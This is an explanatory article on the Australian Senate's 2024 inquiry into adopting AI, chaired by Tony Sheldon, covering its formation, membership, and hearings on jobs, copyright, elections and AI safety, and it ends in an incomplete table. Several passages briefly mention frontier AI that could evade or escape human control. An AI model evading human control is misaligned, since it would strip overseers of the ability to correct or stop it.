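# Tony Sheldon and the Australian Senate's 2024 inquiry into adopting artificial intelligence

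## How the committee was set up in March 2024 and who sat on it

The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament. The Senate created it on 26 March 2024 to examine what the spread of AI would mean for Australia. The committee received 245 public submissions, held five days of public hearings in Canberra and one in Sydney, and delivered its final report that November. Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator for New South Wales and a former leader of the Transport Workers' Union, chaired the committee. He presided over the hearings, questioned witnesses and had a casting vote when the committee split evenly.

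### What the committee could and could not do

A select committee is set up for one inquiry and has the powers that the Senate gives it at the start. The full resolution is in Senate Hansard (2024), the official transcript of debate, under 26 March. The committee could "send for and examine persons and documents", such as by calling a company or government department to a hearing and asking it for papers. It could also sit in public or in private, travel, make interim recommendations, and appoint specialist advisers with the approval of the Senate's President. It could have kept working even if the House of Representatives had been dissolved for an election.

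The committee could not make law, which requires a bill passed by both houses. Its reports were only advice, and the government could ignore them or choose when to respond. The government's response to the interim and final reports (Australian Government, 2026) is dated March 2026, sixteen months after the final report.

### Australian AI policy before the inquiry

Australia had no AI-specific statute when the committee began, and the government was still deciding whether it needed one. In June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had opened a public consultation with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of the final report by the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (2024), drew on that paper. The department had found that Australians were taking up AI slowly by international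 standards, partly because they did not trust it. It therefore held that any decision about new rules should start from how far people were already protected by consumer, corporate, criminal, online safety, administrative, copyright, intellectual property and privacy law.

The government gave an interim response on 17 January 2024. According to Baker McKenzie (2024), a law firm that was urging its clients to make submissions to the inquiry, the response reflected concerns that existing law did not deal well enough with high-risk uses of AI or with frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and did too little to prevent harm before it happened. The government was considering mandatory "guardrails", or binding duties on people who develop or use high-risk systems. When the committee began its work, the government had not yet settled the definition of "high risk", which would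 determine which companies had new obligations.

### The contest over who would run it

The Coalition, the conservative alliance then in opposition, had asked for an AI committee first. James McGrath, a Coalition senator from Queensland, gave notice of one on 26 February 2024, according to the Australian Senate's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 380* (2024), and later withdrew it. On 18 March he put a version to the vote, proposing a joint committee of both houses with eight members, an Opposition chair and a deadline of 29 November. Carol Brown, speaking for the government, objected that the inquiry was too broad, that work was already under way across government, and that the Senate had "more targeted vehicles" for the subject. Senate Hansard (2024) for that day records that the motion lost by 26 votes to 29. All 29 votes against it, including Sheldon's, came from Labor and the Greens.

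McGrath complained afterwards, in *Labor Greens reject inquiry into artificial intelligence*, that Labor and the Greens had chosen to "stick their head in a bucket of sand". Eight days after the vote, the two parties proposed their own committee. Anne Urquhart, the government's chief whip, moved the motion on behalf of Labor's Tim Ayres, the Greens' David Shoebridge and the independent David Pocock. The committee was to have six senators, including a chair from the government and a deputy chair from the Greens, a minor party or the independents.

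McGrath tried to amend the motion to add two terms of reference, one on national security (including cyber security and disinformation) and one on "any related matters", and to give the deputy chair to the Opposition. The amendment failed by 28 votes to 31. The Senate voted on all these changes together, so the result does not show which of them Labor and the Greens objected to, and no government senator gave a reason. McGrath then told them that "you don't need artificial intelligence; you just need some intelligence", and accused them of bringing party politics into the subject after the Coalition had negotiated with Labor in good faith.

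The main motion passed by 33 votes to 26. Labor senators cast only 18 of the 33 votes in favour, and 11 Greens and four crossbenchers cast the rest. Two of those crossbenchers, Jacqui Lambie and Tammy Tyrrell, had supported McGrath's amendment minutes earlier.

Brown's objection to breadth is hard to reconcile with the government's subsequent support for terms of reference that covered health, elections and the environment. The two proposals differed more clearly in who would chair the committee. The idea of a joint committee eventually returned in August 2026, when Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), speaking for the Coalition in *Joint Statement*, welcomed the government's support for one.

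### The seven terms of reference

The resolution told the committee to report on "the opportunities and impacts for Australia" of the uptake of AI, including seven matters:

- **(a) Recent trends and opportunities in developing and adopting AI, in Australia and overseas.** This let the committee ask companies what they were building and ask businesses how they were using it. The wording singles out generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt.
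- **(b) Risks and harms, "including bias, discrimination and error".** The three examples are failings of systems already in use, such as a recruitment tool that marks down one group of applicants. The words before them are much wider.
- **(c) Emerging international approaches to mitigating AI risks.** Here the committee could compare Australia with places that were further along, above all the European Union, whose parliament had approved its AI Act less than two weeks before.
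- **(d) Opportunities to adopt AI in ways that benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth.** Health and climate management are the examples given, so hospitals and researchers had an obvious place to bring evidence.
- **(e) Opportunities to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia.** This covered local developers and what they lacked, and it became a chapter of the final report.
- **(f) Potential threats to democracy and trust in institutions from generative AI.** Deepfakes, meaning fabricated but realistic video or audio of real people, were the main worry. The committee gave this term an interim report of its own, and the Senate later moved the final deadline from 19 September to 26 November 2024 so that the committee could look at the American election.
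- **(g) Environmental impacts of AI and ways of limiting them.** That opened up the electricity and water that data centres use.

None of the seven terms mentions jobs, copyright or catastrophic risk (the danger that AI might cause harm on a vast scale, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping human control), but all three became large parts of the evidence. *Jobs and elections already affected by AI, Senate committee hears* (Johnson, 2024) reports that the witnesses at the Sydney hearing on 21 May included four union bodies, among them Sheldon's old union. By the end, the committee wanted AI developers to license and pay for the copyrighted works they train on, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Good Ancestors Policy (GAP), an Australian advocacy group, saw the inquiry as a chance to raise AI safety with senators. GAP's *Commonwealth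 Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) cites the terms on risk, international approaches and democracy as the ones that allowed it to do so.

The committee could examine matters that its seven terms didn't name because the word "including" in the resolution made those terms examples of what it had to consider. The phrase "impacts for Australia" easily covers lost jobs and copied novels, so the loss of McGrath's "any related matters" made little practical difference to the inquiry. But the Coalition's motion of 18 March had named jobs, skills and copyright, while a writer or a warehouse worker reading the terms that the Senate adopted would have had to work out that the inquiry concerned them.

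The committee also interpreted its terms of reference broadly in other areas. It gave a full chapter to automated decision-making, in which software makes or guides an official decision, though it acknowledged that such software may not use AI. It also defined frontier models as general-purpose systems that could "severely threaten public safety and global security", for example by designing chemical weapons or evading human control.

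### Tony Sheldon

Sheldon, who chaired the committee, came from the labour movement. He worked as a cleaner, a bartender and a garbage collector before becoming a union official, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Tony Sheldon*, and was national secretary of the Transport Workers' Union from 2006 to 2019. His best-known campaign there, Safe Rates, sought minimum pay rates for truck drivers as a road safety measure, on the grounds that low pay pushes them to speed and skip rest. He also campaigned on conditions in the gig economy, where workers take single jobs, such as a food delivery, through an app, usually without employees' rights.

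Sheldon entered the Senate in 2019 promising to serve "as a trade unionist first, and a parliamentarian second", a pledge he repeats in *About Tony*, the biography on his website. Technology companies were a main target of his first speech. InnovationAus, a technology policy news site, reported that he attacked "unaccountable tech titans", called for a digital tax on their Australian revenue, and said that governments had so far been chasing and "must start leading with effective market design and regulation". He made this case for early legislation more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

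In the Senate, Sheldon chaired an inquiry into job security, which examined app-based work at length. The Albanese government's Closing Loopholes laws later allowed the national workplace tribunal to set minimum standards for gig workers and road transport. The second of these laws passed in February 2024, the month before the AI committee began. Sheldon has since credited the laws with a safer and fairer trucking industry, in a joint release on the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Senator Tony Sheldon* page.

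Sheldon's aims for the AI inquiry at its launch are harder to establish. He voted for the motion on 26 March but did not speak to it, and the committee's *Media Releases* page is empty. His aims have to be inferred from his earlier record and from the questions he asked once the hearings began. His earlier record gives good reason to expect that, as chair, he would ask first about workers and large technology companies, but it gives much less indication of how he would treat frontier AI.

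### The six seats

The resolution gave two seats to the government, two to the Opposition, one to the Greens and one to the minor parties and independents. The Select Committee's *Members* page in the final report shows who filled them:

| Senator | Party and place | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Sheldon | Labor, New South Wales | Chair |
| David Shoebridge | Greens, New South Wales | Deputy chair |
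| Fatima Payman | Labor, Western Australia | Member to 4 July 2024 |
| Lisa Darmanin | Labor, Victoria | Member from 4 July 2024 |
| James McGrath | Liberal National, Queensland | Member |
| Linda Reynolds | Liberal, Western Australia | Member |
| David Pocock | Independent, Australian Capital Territory | Member |
| Varun Ghosh | Labor, Western Australia | Participating member |

A participating member such as Ghosh could attend hearings, ask questions and join the committee's private discussions, but could not vote.

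Payman left the committee for reasons unrelated to AI. In June 2024 she crossed the floor to vote for a Greens motion on recognising a Palestinian state, against Labor's position, and on 4 July she left the party to sit as an independent. Her committee seat was one of two that belonged to the government, so Labor filled it with Darmanin. The membership list in the interim report dates the change to 24 June, but the July date in the final report fits her resignation from Labor.

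Labor held two of the six seats, so it could not carry a recommendation alone. But Sheldon had a casting vote, so he and his Labor colleague needed the support of only one other member to tie the vote at three each and let Sheldon decide it. With all six voting, Labor could lose only if the Greens, Pocock and both Coalition senators all opposed it, which was unlikely on most questions about regulating technology companies. Labor's likeliest partners were Shoebridge and Pocock, who had sponsored the inquiry and could press for stronger rules than the government had yet accepted. McGrath and Reynolds could question witnesses as freely as the other members, but when they disagreed with the other four, their remedy was a dissenting report, which they wrote.

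The committee called for written submissions by 10 May 2024, a little over six weeks after the vote.

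## Submissions and the hearings of May and July 2024

The committee held its first hearing on 20 May, ten days after the deadline for submissions. A submission is written evidence that a person or organisation sends to a parliamentary committee, which usually numbers and publishes it. The Select Committee's *Appendix 1* lists 245 submissions. The final report describes them all as public, but the last is listed only as "Confidential", and nine others came from people who withheld their names.

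| Kind of submitter | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Adobe, Atlassian |
| Industry bodies | Tech Council of Australia, Australian Information Industry Association, Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry |
| Unions | Australian Council of Trade Unions, Finance Sector Union, Victorian Trades Hall Council |
| Creative organisations | Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, Australian Association of Voice Actors, Australian Society of Authors |
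| Universities and research bodies | Australian National University, CSIRO, Gradient Institute |
| Regulators and departments | Australian Electoral Commission, Australian Securities and Investments Commission, Department of Home Affairs |
| Rights groups | Human Rights Law Centre, Digital Rights Watch, Human Rights Watch |
| Safety advocates | Good Ancestors Policy, Harmony Intelligence, Existential Risk Observatory |
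| Private individuals | Crispin Rovere, Chelsea Bonner, Hunter Jay |

About a third of the submissions came from individuals, some of them academics, who wrote in their own names or anonymously. Submissions 189 to 216 all came from individuals. Ten submissions came from unions or union federations. Sheldon's former union testified in Sydney but is not on the list of submissions.

These numbers are a poor guide to influence, since a letter from one person and a submission from a national federation each count as one. ScreenHub counted only 16 creative-sector organisations among the 236 submissions available on 17 July (*Do you want AI?*, 2024). Yet creative work and copyright take up more than a third of the final report's chapter on industry and workers.

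### Whether existing law was enough

In January the government had left open whether Australia needed new law for AI or only better use of existing law, and the May hearings began with that question. In evidence quoted in the Select Committee's *Chapter 2*, Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay argued that discrimination law already applies to decisions people make with new technology. Finlay said governments should therefore adapt existing laws first, then write specific rules for any remaining gaps. The broadcaster SBS, the Financial Services Council and DIGI, which represents digital companies, made similar arguments in writing, with more emphasis on avoiding duplication and red tape.

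The government's own proposals paper, published that September, contained the best reply. Many laws assume that a human acts and decides, so when software does, they do not make clear whether its developer or the organisation using it is responsible. People also need to know something about how a system works before they can enforce their rights against its owner. A job applicant with a valid discrimination claim may never find out that a program rejected the application, let alone why. Adapting discrimination law would not help that applicant much without a duty to disclose.

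Joseph Longo, who chaired the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, brought four documents to table at the Sydney hearing on 21 May. They included an article called *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* and the text of his remarks to a symposium that day. According to the Human Technology Institute's *Insight Summary* (2024), he told the symposium that people should avoid thinking of AI as "too complex to be knowable", and that governments and regulators had a duty to ensure that AI systems were explainable.

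Longo was less certain about which new rules would work. In a speech reported in iTnews' *ASIC asks for specific laws around AI misuse*, he questioned whether compulsory risk assessments, which New South Wales has required of its agencies since 2022, would prevent harm. In its written evidence, *Inquiry into the uptake of AI technologies in Australia* (2024), ASIC supported "safe and responsible" use and said the benefits for business could be enormous. By the following year Longo favoured a light touch, according to Capital Brief's *ASIC chair Joe Longo favours light touch approach to AI regulation* (2025), so he can't be counted as a firm supporter of a new AI statute.

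The problem was more urgent in elections, because a fabricated video can do its damage before anyone can go to court. Tom Rogers, the Electoral Commissioner, testified on 20 May, and Pocock later cited his evidence in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*. Pocock also asked the electoral commission for written answers on the transparency of social media advertising and on its contact with the industry department about AI. Shoebridge asked the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics about South Korea's ban on deepfake images and voices in elections.

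The Department of Home Affairs said someone could use generative AI to send politicians thousands of distinct letters, giving them a false idea of what their constituents wanted. It said smear campaigns could mislead voters about a candidate, and that if enough false material circulated, people might stop believing accurate information as well. But the department admitted that work on measuring these effects had barely begun, according to the Select Committee's full final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

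Genevieve Bell, then vice-chancellor of the Australian National University, described AI to the committee as a "stack" of layers, with telecommunications networks, computing and storage at the bottom, the AI technology above them, and the applications that customers use at the top. The committee included this description in its definitions. It is useful for regulation because a different company may control each layer. For example, a rule about electricity would apply to the owner of a data centre, and one about training data to the developer of a model.

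### Unions and employers on AI at work

Joseph Mitchell, assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, told the Sydney hearing that employers in some industries would use AI to automate tasks and might cut jobs, and that employers in almost every industry could use it to manage the workers who stayed. Mitchell wanted workers to have clear rights to representation and to "transparency, consultation and negotiation" over AI, according to the Select Committee's *Chapter 4*.

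Other unions gave examples of the second change. The Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees' Association, which represents retail workers, described rostering apps that employers use to change shifts without the consultation the law requires. Casual staff who need extra hours have to keep checking the app, and parents have less chance to ask for a roster that fits around their children. The Victorian Trades Hall Council listed keystroke logging, email monitoring and cameras, and warned that employers could use AI to predict who was likely to take industrial action.

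The ACTU also argued that consultation produces better results. It cited data showing that, among workplaces that had adopted AI, those with union representation, works councils or safety committees were less likely to expose workers to risks such as heavy loads, fumes and long hours. This is only a correlation, and the ACTU's summary does not rule out that employers who consult their staff run safer workplaces for other reasons. The same weakness applies to the Trades Hall Council's contrast between Swedish mines, where workers helped to introduce automation, and British factories that laid people off and then rehired them.

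The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, had studied nursing, retail and the public service, and found that workers were "invisible bystanders" whom nobody consulted. Nicholas Davis of the institute thought this wasted the technology and put people at risk, since workers know how to fit a tool to their jobs and are often the first to see it causing harm.

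Business groups disputed the scale of the threat to jobs more than the value of consulting staff. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry cited an International Labour Organisation estimate that AI could fully automate 2.3 per cent of the world's jobs and assist with 13 per cent. These global averages may be too low for Australia, where both the gains and the disruption could be larger. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, put services at about 90 per cent of Australian employment and saw great potential for generative AI in that sector.

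The estimates of economic benefit also gave the committee little to rely on. The Productivity Commission quoted an estimate of up to $115 billion in productivity gains from generative AI by 2030, but warned that robust forecasts were difficult. The Chamber quoted an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey of $170 billion to $600 billion for AI and automation together. The top of McKinsey's range is more than five times the figure the Commission quoted, partly because the two estimates measure different things.

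Both sides supported retraining, but the Finance Sector Union doubted that it would help the people who most needed it. The union argued that the jobs most exposed to automation tended to require less education, and that people who lost them were unlikely to move into the new jobs created by AI. If that is right, total employment might not fall even as particular groups of workers became considerably worse off.

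Business groups mostly wanted regulation that was proportionate to risk, built on existing law and consistent with overseas rules. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body that testified in Sydney, accepted transparency as a key principle of responsible AI and later supported defining "high risk" through general principles and a list of examples. The Australian Institute of Company Directors cited Productivity Commission advice that Australia should not adopt stricter rules than other countries. The ACTU's demand went further because it would give workers a say before their employer introduced any system, even one regulators considered low risk.

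The most promising compromise came from work health and safety law, which places a general duty on employers to identify and reduce risks, requires them to consult workers, and lets workers stop work when they face serious and imminent danger. Such a law does not need to list dangerous machines, so Parliament would not have to amend it whenever a new AI product appeared. Mitchell raised the comparison in May, and two Australian technology companies agreed with it in July. Michael Gately of Trellis Data called the idea "brilliant", and John Leiseboer of Quintessence Labs said that AI products used at work should meet safety requirements. Support from companies that would have to comply is better evidence that the model is workable than support from unions alone, though neither company speaks for the industry.

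### Copied work and cloned voices

On 16 July the committee moved to Canberra and heard from people who said they had already lost work to AI. Cooper Mortlock, a voice actor and member of the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), was working on an animated series when the producers ended his contract in 2022. The Shepparton News reported his allegation that they then used an AI tool to clone his voice without his knowledge or payment. The committee also heard that another actor's digital voice had appeared in a pornographic advertisement without her consent (Dudley-Nicholson, *Calls for law as AI rogues plunder Australian creatives*).

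Claire Pullen, who led the Australian Writers' Guild, told the senators that generative models "rely on infringing Australian intellectual property", Information Age reported. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, images and sound, much of which they copy, or "scrape", from the web. Copyright gives authors control over copying, but these authors had not agreed to this use or received any money for it.

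The Australian Copyright Council thought such training could well be unlawful in Australia. Australian law allows copying without permission only for certain purposes, such as research, criticism and parody, and only if the use is fair. The council doubted that a court would find it fair to copy books in order to build a product that competes with them. AI developers in the United States were relying on a more flexible exception there, called fair use. The group that handles copyright for Australian schools and technical colleges complained that Australia's lack of a similar rule was holding back AI. The Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for authors and publishers, replied that developers could buy licences, and that more than 24 cases in American courts were testing whether fair use covered training.

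Creative groups wanted consent and payment but differed on the details. The screen guilds proposed an opt-in system, in which a developer would need permission before training on a work, and further payments whenever a company made money from the model's output. The further payments would be much harder to administer, because a model draws on many works at once and its output rarely shows which ones influenced it. The MEAA asked for consent, compensation and a right to opt out, along with published summaries of training data, without which an artist has little chance of proving that a developer used a particular work.

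Voice actors had a further problem because copyright protects a script or a recording, but the law is much less clear about the sound of a person's voice. The Australian Association of Voice Actors asked for rules on consent, transparency and labelling, and for a non-transferable moral right over one's voice and likeness, according to In the Cove's *Why A Lane Cove Local Is Pushing For AI Regulation In Canberra*. The ban on transfer matters because actors often have little bargaining power, and producers might otherwise require them to sign the right away in every contract.

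The evidence about creative work was strongest on specific cases like Mortlock's and weaker on how widespread the harm was. In one survey, 94 per cent of the Australian Writers' Guild members who responded expected AI to harm their livelihoods, but that figure doesn't show how many had already been harmed. Some creative workers also used AI themselves, including 22 per cent of MEAA members in one survey and 40 per cent of respondents to another by the National Association for the Visual Arts.

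Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, has promoted its image generator, Firefly, as trained on images it has licensed and works whose copyright has expired. If Adobe can build a commercial product this way, developers can't argue that all useful generative AI requires copying without permission, although stock images are easier to license than the text of the internet. Sheldon and Shoebridge questioned Adobe about image licensing, and Sheldon followed up in writing about Firefly's use of public domain images.

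Pullen saw some hope in the hearings. According to IF Magazine's *AWG cautiously optimistic about positive AI use out of Senate Inquiry*, she thought other industries were taking steps towards responsible AI use, even if the creative industries were not yet benefiting.

### Official decisions, audits and the pace of adoption

Lawyers and rights groups were more concerned about governments and companies using AI to make decisions about people. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, warned about "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace. People normally need to know the reasons for an official decision to challenge it, so they may have no practical way to appeal if a department can't explain its software. The council also pointed to uses of AI that the European Union was banning, including social scoring and compiling facial recognition databases.

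Some people had proposed using AI to classify applicants to the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Researchers at the University of New South Wales cautioned that software built around statistical norms may deal badly with people whose circumstances are unusual, including many of those the scheme exists to support. The UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission to Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI* recommended learning from other countries without copying their mistakes. The Human Rights Law Centre was readier to follow Europe and wanted a law like the EU's AI Act, under which developers must document their systems and identify AI-generated content.

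The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI professors, preferred an audit body to fixed legal requirements. The group argued that because foreign companies build most AI products, Australia should concentrate on holding them to their own statements about those products, much as food regulators do. An auditor could also change its tests as models improved. But this kind of audit depends heavily on what a company chooses to promise, so a company could avoid most scrutiny of its product's safety by saying little about it.

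Anton van den Hengel, a computer scientist at the University of Adelaide, told the committee on 16 July that Australia's "focus on risk instead of opportunity" had made it slow to adopt AI and benefit from it, according to the university's *AI is the technology of our time* (2024). The Australian Nursing and Midwifery Federation instead attributed slow adoption in its own field to distrust of the systems, concerns about privacy and bias, and poor regulation. Strict rules would delay the benefits of AI if van den Hengel was right, but good rules would bring them sooner if the federation was. Both explanations could be partly true, and neither he nor the federation offered the committee a test that could separate them.

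Health was a main subject of the hearing on 17 July. Steve Robson, president of the Australian Medical Association, expected AI to transform medical care but also saw "enormous challenges". The Queensland Nurses and Midwives' Union listed early detection of melanoma among the ways AI was already improving care, but the Department of Health described an algorithm that was worse at finding melanoma on darker skin because its developers had trained it mainly on fair-skinned patients. A hospital using such a tool could see its overall results improve while still missing more cancers in patients with darker skin, and it might not notice unless it checked the results for each group separately.

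Annie Butler, federal secretary of the nurses' federation, said AI should assist clinicians without taking over from them. Butler said patients often remember "the hand that touched you" more than the machines.

Parks Australia, which manages national parks, gave more hopeful environmental evidence that day about Healthy Country AI, a project that helps rangers monitor the land with drones and image recognition. Shoebridge asked Parks Australia for more detail, and asked CSIRO, the national science agency, about funding to replace Setonix, a supercomputer in Perth.

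### What Sheldon asked

When witnesses can't answer fully at a hearing, or a senator thinks of something later, the committee can put a question on notice, which the witness answers in writing. The Select Committee published the subject of each answer. Sheldon's name appears on seven sets of answers from the witnesses of May and July:

| Witness | Subject | Sheldon asked | Answer received |
|---|---|---|---|
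| CSIRO | Time frames for introducing safeguards | 20 May | 17 June |
| Gradient Institute | Decline of Australian AI | 20 May | 17 June |
| Human Rights Law Centre | AI in public decisions, and AI regulation (with Darmanin) | 16 July | 30 July |
| Adobe | Image licensing and deepfake rules (with Shoebridge) | 16 July | 8 August |
| Kingston AI Group | Audit standards | 9 August, in writing | 23 August |
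| Atlassian | Various | 9 August, in writing | 23 August |
| Adobe | Firefly's use of public domain images | 9 August, in writing | 31 August |

In May, Sheldon asked CSIRO when safeguards could be in place and asked the Gradient Institute, a research body that works on responsible AI, why Australia was falling behind. The institute's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, appeared for 45 minutes, according to the institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024). Sheldon's two questions suggest that he was interested in building an Australian industry as well as restraining foreign companies.

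None of the seven subjects mentions workers, which is surprising given Sheldon's career, but the list omits questions that witnesses answered on the spot. Union officials would rarely have needed extra time to explain their position on consultation. The Human Rights Law Centre also addressed work directly in its reply to Sheldon and Darmanin. It argued that safety law, with its duty to remove or reduce risks, offered "a valuable framework" for regulating AI. This gave the chair support from outside the union movement for an idea that the committee later recommended.

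Shoebridge's questions on notice in May received eight sets of answers, compared with two for Sheldon's. Sheldon used written questions more as the inquiry went on. He sent the three in the table on 9 August, a week before Google, Amazon and Meta appeared.

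## The hearings of August and September 2024: technology companies and safety advocates

Amazon, Google and Microsoft testified in Canberra on 16 August, at the committee's fifth public hearing. Regan (2024), in *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry*, expected Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to testify the same day, but its executives did not appear until the sixth hearing, on 11 September. Senators wanted to know what data the companies had used to train their models, and whether they had asked permission or paid for it.

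### Amazon's recordings, narrators and warehouses

Amazon sent Matt Levey, its head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand, and Nicole Foster, who directs global AI policy for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Varun Ghosh, the Labor participating member, asked about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. *Alexa* (Pash, 2024) explains that an Alexa speaker listens constantly for its wake word and converts the question that follows into text. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, Levey confirmed that Amazon trains its AI on a "limited number of voice recordings" from people's homes to "improve the service". He and Foster could not tell the senators how many recordings Amazon used.

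Levey was less forthcoming about creative work. Asked whether Amazon trained its models on the films, books and recordings that Australians had supplied to Prime Video, Kindle and Audible, he replied that he was "not familiar with the answer to that question" and took it on notice. Sheldon said "it defies belief" that Amazon could not tell the committee. The Australian Society of Authors, which published the exchange, called such answers "obfuscation". Creators around the world had been asking this for more than a year, so Amazon had good reason to prepare an answer, even if a policy executive may not have known what engineers put in a dataset.

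The question mattered most for Audible, because Amazon was testing whether AI-generated narrators could replace voice actors in audiobooks. If Amazon had trained a synthetic narrator on Audible's catalogue, the actors' own recordings would have helped to replace them. AAP reported that the company said it was keeping pace with technology and what publishers wanted. Senators also asked Levey about voice actors' demand for control over synthetic copies of their voices, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives should be 'terrified' their work is being used* (2024). InDaily's *Amazon wants AI-voice audiobooks and copyright law change* (2024) reported that one senator called Amazon's treatment of voice actors "reprehensible".

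Lisa Darmanin, Sheldon's Labor colleague, asked about limits on the surveillance of workers. France's data protection authority had fined Amazon €32 million earlier that year for "excessively intrusive" monitoring in its warehouses, and the company had used AI-powered cameras and wearable devices in US vans and warehouses for at least three years. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, Amazon replied that it did not use the technology behind the French fine in Australia and that it would support "reasonable limits regarding surveillance". That assurance covers only one technology and leaves open how else Amazon monitors its Australian staff.

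### Google and Microsoft on copyright and market power

Lucinda Longcroft, Google's director of government affairs and public policy for Australia and New Zealand, conceded to the committee that Google trains its AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment. She argued that doing otherwise would be harmful. Copyright in most countries lasts for at least 70 years after an author's death, so a model trained only on works out of copyright would know little about modern events or social issues such as LGBTQI rights. Longcroft predicted that such a model would be biased, or ignorant of a large part of society.

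Speaking for Amazon, Foster made a similar argument. She said that Australia's stricter copyright law could keep developers from training on material that represents Australian society, and that the availability of content would be "key in ensuring that non-dominant cultures are represented". Both companies wanted Australia to relax the law. Search Engine Land reported that Google had already asked the government to allow training on copyrighted content, with "workable opt-outs" for owners who objected.

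These are good arguments for training on recent Australian work, but they do not justify giving it to developers for free. Google and Amazon could buy licences, as the Copyright Agency had told the committee. Licensing every page on the web would be impractical because the pages have so many owners, but publishers, broadcasters and record companies are much easier to find and bargain with. When the committee asked whether Amazon's concern for Australian culture extended to paying Australian creators, the company declined to respond.

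Foster also told senators that developers can use "memory suppression" to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. This would help authors whose work a chatbot might otherwise reproduce, but it wouldn't address objections to the copying that took place during training. Amazon promises to cover customers who are sued over the output of its AI products, unless they should have known the output might infringe. The committee took this exception as a sign that the safeguards don't fully work. That may be right, but a cautious lawyer would probably include the same exception even for a product that worked well.

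Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director for responsible AI, answered the questions about personal data. She said that Google does not train on data from customers of Google Cloud and Workspace, its services for organisations, unless they give written permission or opt in. When senators asked about Gmail and Google Books, Doshi said that "our models are trained on publicly available information from the web". Her answer appears to rule out private emails, which are not publicly available, but it leaves unclear what Google does with books it has scanned or videos that people post on YouTube.

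Earlier that month, a judge in the United States had found that Google ran an illegal monopoly in search. Sheldon asked whether the company was also dominant in Australia, and Longcroft said it was not, according to Startup Daily (2024). The question was relevant to AI because a company with popular search, email and video services collects data that smaller developers cannot get.

An AI assistant suddenly spoke during Google's session, and senators asked whether the witnesses were using it to answer questions. Longcroft said AI had played no part in her answers. Swan (2024) reported in the Sydney Morning Herald that Sheldon asked for a transcript of the assistant's prompts. There is no evidence that the assistant supplied any of the testimony.

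Microsoft, then the largest investor in OpenAI, focused on economic benefits. Steven Worrall, a corporate vice-president, told the committee that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the Australian economy. The Productivity Commission had quoted the $115 billion figure with caution. Shoebridge put several questions on notice to Microsoft, which answered within two weeks. David Pocock asked the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the federal government's use of technology, what its trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had cost.

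### The case for an AI safety institute

Greg Sadler, chief executive of GAP, and Soroush Pour of Harmony Intelligence, an AI safety company, gave evidence on the same day. Sadler also coordinated Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that had made its own submission. Sadler and Pour were more concerned about what AI models might become able to do than about how companies built them, which had taken up much of the senators' time at the hearing.

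GAP's submission relied on commitments Australia had made in the Bletchley Declaration, which it and 27 other signatories agreed to in November 2023 at the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because its abilities are "not fully understood and therefore hard to predict". GAP noted that they had also promised to develop ways of evaluating these models, support an international network of safety research, and cooperate more closely on the risks.

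GAP's proposed AI safety institute would do much the same work. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research into their safety, and work with similar bodies overseas. It could look for dangerous abilities that a developer had never mentioned, which the Kingston AI Group's proposed auditors might miss. But testers need access to a model, and they can't stop its release unless the law gives somebody that power. The institute would therefore complement binding rules on developers, not replace them.

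GAP also wanted Australia to reduce the risk of biological weapons by changing its biosecurity import conditions, known as BICON, to require suppliers to screen synthetic DNA for safety. Specialist companies make DNA to order, and someone could use them to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. A capable AI model could make this easier by supplying expertise that the person lacked. An advantage of screening is that it does not depend on predicting what the next model can do, because an attacker needs the physical materials whatever advice a chatbot gives.

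GAP cited a University of Queensland survey of attitudes to AI as evidence that the public wanted action. Respondents chose compulsory audits of AI before release as their second-highest priority. The survey is useful evidence of political support for testing, but it provides little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because most respondents would have had no special knowledge of the subject.

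Other submissions supported a public body to oversee AI, with functions such as evaluating models. One came from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, and another from the technology services company Infosys, which has wider interests. The *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024) also supported such a body. ADM+S, too, has wider interests, as a research centre on automated decision-making, a field mostly concerned with harms that software already causes. A government could therefore want such a body even if it thought catastrophe unlikely, because one that can test whether a model helps with weapons could also test it for bias or error.

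The committee received little direct argument that catastrophic risks were exaggerated. When Anton van den Hengel complained in July about Australia's focus on risk, he was concerned with the pace of adoption. The Law Council of Australia listed "existential risks" in its submission, but used the term for concerns about what it means to be human. Academics at RMIT University came closer to a contrary view, arguing that generative AI typically responds to a person's prompts. If so, an AI system that evades human control is harder to imagine, although a person could still misuse one. However, the academics were discussing jobs and did not set out to answer the safety advocates.

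Senators took the two organisations seriously enough to give them homework. GAP and Harmony Intelligence returned five sets of answers to questions on notice, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*:

| Senator | Subject | Answer received |
|---|---|---|
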